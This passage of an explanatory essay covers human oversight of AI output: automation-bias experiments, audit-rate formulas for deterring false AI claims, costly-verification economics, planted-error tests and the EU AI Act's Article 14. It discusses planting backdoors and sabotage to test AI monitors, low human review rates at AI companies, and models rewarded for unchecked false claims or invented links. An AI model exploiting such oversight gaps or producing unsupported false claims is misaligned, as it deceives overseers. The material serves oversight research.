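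Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. A third group used a form of decomposition, in which Google's Gemini model split the task, filled in the parts it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person.

| | Alone | With candidate answers | With subtasks |
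|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy on items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. With help, people were right more often on items the model got right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. But they corrected far fewer of the model's errors, and correcting those errors is the main reason to have a person check.

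The researchers use two quantities to measure what people could add. Opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, and risk is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. The results below compare people working alone with Sonnet, per 1,000 items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

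The opportunity is therefore 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to use would gain the full 12.7 points and reach 78.0%, failing only on items where both answers were wrong. In general, ideal selection beats the better of the two sources by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Giving people help reduced this potential. With candidate answers, people corrected 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, so the opportunity fell to about 7%. Even ideal selection would have reached only about 72%. With subtasks, the best possible result with Gemini fell from 76.6% to about 71%.

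When Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another candidate answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the set about lying AI systems and 16% in a set about emotional conversations. They would have chosen it more often by picking at random. People couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so its reasons for that answer were probably more convincing than its reasons for the others. With the subtasks, people often had little to do except review. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

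Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that people were assigned to them at random, so the groups may have differed. Some groups were also very small. Accuracy on unsafe agent plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, but only 11 people judged those plans without help. The advice was also sometimes worse than the comparison suggests. On questions that needed a web search, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, but the model giving advice could not search, while the version it was compared with could. Still, both methods reduced corrections by similar amounts, which makes a real effect more likely.

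### Choosing between the person and the model

Nobody knows in advance whether the human or Sonnet is right, so a system needs a rule for choosing between their answers, which researchers call routing. A rule that chose the human answer at random would lose more right answers than it gained, because only people were right on 127 items and only Sonnet was right on 155. Suppose a better rule chose the human answer on 60% of those 127 items and on 20% of the other 155. It would gain 76 right answers and lose 31, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 69.8%.

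The rules that Shi and colleagues tested mostly relied on confidence, for example by using the person's answer when the model was unsure. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the better single source.

Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers a person should check. Stated confidence scored 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 50%. For people, the level of agreement among the three raters scored 64%. Adjusting the confidence figures to match the true error rates didn't solve this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which items to send to a person.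 A rule that sends low-confidence items to a person will also miss the model's confident errors, where a person's correction would be most useful.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble with an earlier collection of 1,886 items. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, and the opportunity was 8.9%. Their best rule gained 0.4 points over the model alone, far too little to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. On the items about deception, using the model's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones worked no better than guessing.

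Their results on assistance are less positive than they first look. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from people who adopted correct suggestions. The 0.6-point lead over the model is less than one item in 122.

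In both studies, this kind of help mainly moved people towards the model's answer. The studies differ on whether it also stopped people from making corrections they would have made without help. This may be because Xu and colleagues used only items on which the model was unsure. People did badly on these items without help, so there were fewer corrections for the help to prevent.

### Evidence or another model's word

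A tool gives the planner evidence, rather than just a second opinion, when the planner can check its output. If a critic objects that the chatbot ignored a large study, the planner can look up the study, so it doesn't matter whether the critic is usually reliable. If the critic has no objection, the planner is relying on the critic's ability to find errors.

Suppose 20 of 100 hard claims are wrong, and the planner can quickly dismiss any false objections. A critic that catches 60% of the errors leaves 8 among the 88 remaining claims, an error rate of 9%, which is low enough for the planner to use them. A critic that catches 10% leaves 18 errors among 98 claims, or 18%, so the planner should leave them all out.

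A debate has the same weakness, because an argument may contain a flaw that the opponent doesn't find. Prover-estimator debate reduces this weakness by counting doubts against an argument even if nobody can locate the error. Machine-checked proof removes it for logical errors, because the kernel checks every step. With decomposition, the planner may have good evidence for each part but still depend on the model having asked the right questions.

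A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Choosing the better of the two models' answers on every test item would have scored 74.9%, while choosing the better answer between either model and unassisted people would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%. A critic model from another company may miss many of the errors that the planner most needs it to find.

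People's judgments are most useful as a check when they form them before seeing the model's answer, or at least base them on something else. Shi and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. The planner could try this by asking the chatbot for the main studies on both sides, with links to the relevant passages, and reading some of them before asking for a conclusion. This would not reveal which studies the chatbot had left out. Somebody has to test the chatbot and the critic on questions with known answers to find out how often the chatbot leaves out important studies, or how often the critic notices.

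## Rules that decide what gets checked

Even with better tools, overseers can still choose what they check, and they will often choose what is easiest. An organisation can remove that choice by setting a rule in advance, such as requiring checks on a random sample of outputs.

### Random audits

Suppose a source that doesn't know the answer can admit it, which earns nothing, or make a false claim. A false claim gains the source g if nobody detects it and costs the source P if somebody does. The overseer audits a random share a of all claims, and an audit reveals a false claim with probability d. On average, a false claim earns

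(1 − ad)g − adP.

False claims stop paying when this is zero or less, which requires an audit rate of

a ≥ g / [d(g + P)].

The table shows the minimum rate when g is 1.

| Detection probability | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 5% | No rate is enough | 20% |

Harder claims therefore need more audits, but people tend to check them less, like the volunteers on X who left notes on hard claims unrated. Auditing all claims at the same rate doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 9, a 20% rate would make false quotations unprofitable, but a false claim about the research would still gain 0.4 on average.

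Auditing hard claims also takes much more work. For every 100 quotations, the planner would open 11 links at 2 minutes each, or 22 minutes. For every 100 research claims, they would skim abstracts for 33, or almost four and a half hours. Skimming was never worthwhile under the single-claim rule, but it can be worthwhile as a deterrent. If audits cut the error rate of hard claims from 18% to 10%, the planner would gain 8 minutes on average by accepting one, instead of losing 1.6, and the audits would take only 2.7 minutes per claim.

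Audits at the minimum rate deter only claims that the source is sure are false. The planner also wants to avoid claims with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The penalty would have to rise from 9 to 59 to deter those without more audits.

### What a penalty means for a model

During training, the penalty is a lower score for the answer instead of a fine. The model needs no information about the audits, because training favours whatever scores best on average. The audit condition therefore describes when training will favour "I don't know" over a false claim.

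The penalty depends on how developers collect ratings. If raters only choose between two answers, losing a comparison may lower the reward about as much as winning one raises it. When the penalty P equals the gain g, the audit rate must be at least 56% if checks reveal 90% of false claims, and no audit rate is high enough if they reveal only 30%. Developers who score answers directly can make the penalty as large as they like.

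Large penalties are harmful if audits sometimes flag true claims as false. Let d be the probability that an audit catches a false claim and f the probability that it wrongly flags a true one, and suppose accepted claims earn the same reward g whether true or false. At the lowest audit rate that deters false claims, a true claim keeps a share 1 − f/d of its reward. If a skim catches 30% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones, true claims keep two thirds of their reward. If an audit flags 5% of each, true claims keep none of it, and the model learns to make neither kind of claim. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the audit flags true and false claims equally often.

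Some AI-written research may belong in this category. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research is likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, partly because AI agents make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. The paper makes this argument about future systems without measuring the effect, and it acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

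After training ends, an audit penalizes the model only if the developer uses the result in later training. The overseer can still use audits to learn how often the model is wrong.

People at AI companies review AI activity at much lower rates than those in the table. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. If people picked transcripts at random at a rate of 0.01% and never missed a problem, the penalty would have to be almost 10,000 times the gain to deter misbehavior. In practice, the monitors select what people see, so any deterrence comes almost entirely from the monitors.

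### Checking the claim that would change the decision

Economists who study costly verification ask when to check people who have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a town has money to redesign one street, and several neighbourhood groups want it. Each group knows how much its own street would benefit. The council can pay to check a group's claim, but it can't fine a group for exaggerating.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best rule for this kind of problem. The council names a favoured group and a threshold in advance. If every other group's claim is below the threshold, the favoured group gets the money and the council checks nothing. Otherwise, the council checks the highest claim and gives that group the money only if the claim is true. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a group that exaggerates enough to win will be checked.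 *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simple proof that a threshold rule is best.

The threshold rises with the cost of a check, so more expensive checks are made less often. Suppose each street's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and every group's claim costs the same to check. Giving the money to the favoured group unchecked yields 50 on average. Looking for a better option is worthwhile only if another group claims at least 20 when a check costs 2, or at least 40 when it costs 8.

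The council has a reasonable default, so it can do without the other groups' claims. An overseer with a good default should check only claims that would change the decision. For the planner, this means not checking a research claim if the memo would recommend the same thing without it. This seems to contradict the audit condition, which requires more checks on hard claims, but audits are for an overseer who wants to use every claim.

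The result depends on the council being able to withhold the money until it has checked. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies checks made after the decision, when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many competitors, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random, so making a claim bigger brings no advantage once it is above the threshold. By analogy, raters who can't penalise exaggeration heavily shouldn't keep increasing the reward for answers that sound more impressive.

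An overseer may also have time to check only one part of a claim. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two things that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one.

Letting the speaker choose what the listener checks can reduce wrong decisions. Suppose each of the two things has a score from 0 to 100, all combinations are equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 100. A listener who always checks the same score and accepts if it is at least 50 will be wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker picks the score to check and the listener accepts only if it is at least 67, the error rate falls to about 17%. The planner could ask the chatbot which study best supports its claim and read that one, but should then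 demand stronger support than they would from a study picked at random.

In these models, checks always reveal the truth and the source understands the rule. We could expect the same behaviour from a chatbot only if its training rewarded it according to the rule.

### Separate error rates for each kind of claim

The single-claim rule and the audit condition suggest a rough, practical audit scheme that sorts claims by how much harm an error would do and how easy the claims are to check.

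| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Check a small random sample | Check a larger random sample, and accept the rest if few are wrong |
| High stakes | Check every claim | Leave the claim out, or check it thoroughly if the decision needs it |

Overseers should keep a separate error rate for each group, since accuracy on quotations is weak evidence of accuracy on research summaries. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for oversight systems. Organisations would instruct an AI to sabotage work in a test environment. They would then report the share of attempts that the oversight system detected, overall and by type of task. The breakdown matters because an overall rate can hide poor detection on hard tasks. If a system detected 90% of attempts on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, and 95% of the tasks were easy, its overall detection rate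 would be 86%.

Estimating separate error rates for easy and hard claims takes a lot of checking. Suppose the planner thoroughly checks 50 hard claims and finds that 9 are wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 31%. The planner can conclude that the 2% rate for easy claims doesn't apply to hard ones, but not whether the rate for hard claims is above one in six, the point at which accepting them stops being worthwhile.

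Error rates from quick checks also need to be corrected, because a skim misses some errors. If the planner finds errors in 5.4% of the claims they skim, and skimming catches 30% of errors, the real error rate is 18%. The planner can make this correction only if they know the 30% figure, and measuring it requires testing how many known errors a skim catches.

The scheme also requires somebody to sort the claims, and a chatbot can make that harder by attaching a sweeping conclusion to an accurate quotation. Using the model's own confidence to choose which claims to check would avoid the sorting, but it barely helped in the studies by Shi and colleagues.

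### Fewer, deeper checks

At the minimum audit rate, the average audit effort per claim is c/d multiplied by g/(g + P), so the audit with the lowest ratio of effort to detection probability (c/d) requires the least effort per claim. The eight-minute skim has a ratio of about 27. A 20-minute check that revealed 90% of errors would have a ratio of 22, so the planner could do a third as many checks and spend less time overall.

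The best depth of checking depends on the kind of claim. Under Lijo's exponential formula, each additional minute of checking finds less than the one before, so brief, frequent checks take the least total time as long as the required audit rate stays below 100%. Deeper checks are better when a little effort finds almost nothing, which is probably true of a large body of research. They can also raise the detection probability above 10%. With a penalty of 9, no audit rate is enough below that level.

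Deeper checks delay audited claims longer and produce fewer results from which to estimate error rates. People doing them also have to examine the claim as a whole, which the auditors Griffith and colleagues interviewed tended not to do. Nobody seems to have directly compared deep and shallow audits of AI output.

### Planted errors

An organisation can test its overseers by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

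Real threats are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but they did not consistently become worse at telling targets from other items. Studies with less precise results tended to report bigger shifts toward that answer, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

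Part of this shift is reasonable, because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare. It is a mistake only if a miss is harmful enough to justify more false alarms. But the shift means that the share of errors reviewers catch can fall as an AI improves. A reviewer who catches most errors when one output in ten is wrong may catch a smaller share when one in a thousand is. These experiments involved searching images, and the effect may differ for people reading text.

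Planted targets can partly restore detection of rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always contained one, and told people after each of these whether they had found it, people also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

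In the next experiment, 160 participants had to look for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. The more often a letter was planted, the more people improved at finding it, and they did not improve at finding a letter that was never planted. In a smaller experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Participants did not inspect more items in displays without a target, but they looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often.

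Organisations can easily plant a false quotation or a wrong sum. A summary that misleads by leaving out studies is much harder to write, and only someone who knows the research well can be sure that it misleads. Planted errors will therefore tend to be easy ones, and they could draw overseers' attention further towards the errors they already find.

The benefit isn't guaranteed even for matching errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having each image screened twice. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

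Feedback on every item can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned after each image whether they had been right shifted further towards answering that no target was present. This fits the results of Becker and colleagues, who gave feedback only on the planted displays. People who get feedback on every item keep seeing how rare targets are, while planted targets make them seem more common.

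Planted errors can measure detection even if they don't improve it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They note that clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate everyday detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, few rejected a planted dangerous command, which suggests that reviewers could still do poorly.

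These tests should record what overseers do as well as what they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they changed their own ratings after seeing only 21% of the planted errors, close to the 17% for correct outputs. Some of their ratings may already have been right, so keeping them was not always a mistake.

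Planted errors also make it possible to pay raters for accuracy, which helped a little in the experiments on mazes and film questions. For hard claims, the bonus would have to be very large. If 5% of items contain a planted error and raters are paid only for finding them, the bonus for each find must be 44 minutes' pay to make a two-minute check of a quotation worthwhile. For the eight-minute skim, it would have to be almost nine hours' pay.

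Planting errors has other, more obvious costs. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, one in six displays was a plant in the part where planted targets were scattered. That rate would add a lot of work for a busy reviewer. Overseers may also resent being tricked, and somebody has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

### Letting people see the system fail

Overseers can also encounter a system's failures during their own training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. A decision aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the underlying readings. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still not thoroughly enough.

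This study comes closer than most to establishing complacency as Moray and Inagaki defined it, because the researchers compared what participants looked at with what they needed to see. But the sample was small, and the underlying readings were available to anyone. If the planner saw a chatbot get a research summary wrong, they might trust the next summary less but still have no quick way to check it.

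The effect may also wear off, as the effect of a visible failure seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. Repeating the training takes time, and people may start rejecting correct output if the training exaggerates how often the system fails. A planner could train on a realistic mix of past answers, including a few that were convincing but wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

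Some systems make users record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that they can't simply go along with it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, which is any design that interrupts people and makes them think before they accept an AI's output.

Buçinca and colleagues tested several forcing designs in 2021, including one that asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that, in single decisions, forcing designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people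 in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, and others answered both kinds. A control group got no questions.

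According to the paper, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. They did significantly better than the questions about changed steps, but not significantly better than no questions at all. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions made feedback less accurate than in the control group. That analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way.

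Judging first works best when the overseer can form a useful opinion unaided. A radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but the planner's first opinion about two hundred studies would be little more than a guess. Judging first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could limit the extra time by requiring overseers to judge first in a random tenth of cases. Those cases would also show how often people and the AI disagree when neither has influenced the other.

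### No credit without checkable support

Under a burden-of-proof rule, an overseer gives a claim no credit unless it comes with support that someone can check. This makes g zero for unsupported claims in the audit condition, so false ones gain nothing even if nobody audits them. In training, raters would score an unsupported claim no higher than an admission that the model doesn't know.

Suppose 18 of the planner's 100 hard claims are wrong. The chatbot can cite passages that seem to confirm 41 of the 82 true claims and 2 of the 18 false ones, and each passage takes 2 minutes to read. The planner accepts these 43 claims and leaves out the rest. They gain 534 minutes after subtracting the reading time, whereas accepting all 100 claims would lose 160 minutes. They also miss out on the 41 true claims that the chatbot couldn't support, which would have been worth 820 minutes.

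The rule fails if nobody reads the support. Li and Aral found that invented links raised trust as much as real ones, so a model could learn to add links that only look right. But links are easy to check, and opening a random 11% of them would deter false ones if opening a false link exposes it 90% of the time and the penalty is nine times the gain from a false link. These checks wouldn't deter a model from citing real studies selectively.

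A rule that gives credit for checkable details may help honest sources, as it seemed to when Nahari and colleagues warned participants that such details would count. But it also rewards padding, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification, and favours subjects where proof is easy to find.

Losing true claims is most serious when they are warnings. An engineer who suspects that a bridge is unsafe may not be able to prove it yet, and an AI system could be in the same position. Overseers can reduce this loss by applying the rule only to what they accept, not to what they investigate. An unsupported warning would then not be enough to close the bridge permanently, but it could still justify sending an inspector.

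### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

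Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 of the Act requires awareness of automation bias, not a reduction in it, so providers may decide that a warning in the instructions is enough. They argue for a stricter reading because the article also says that oversight must be effective. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since a group of Greek teachers were wary of AI grading but still deferred to its harsh grades.

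The article also puts the duty on providers, although the organisation that uses the system controls the overseers' workload, training and time. A separate article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. A focus on overreliance could also encourage designs that make people reject too much correct output, which would harm the organisation and the people its decisions affect.

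Enforcement would be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and the right decision is often uncertain. Planted errors could help with both problems because they provide many decisions with known answers, but the article doesn't require them.

These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. Under the amended Article 113, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

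Article 14 specifies which outputs people must check in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. Even this has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. For everything else, oversight must be in proportion to the risks, but the article leaves open which outputs people should check and how often. Technical standards could fill in the details, but the only one for high-risk systems that had appeared by October 2026 covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.
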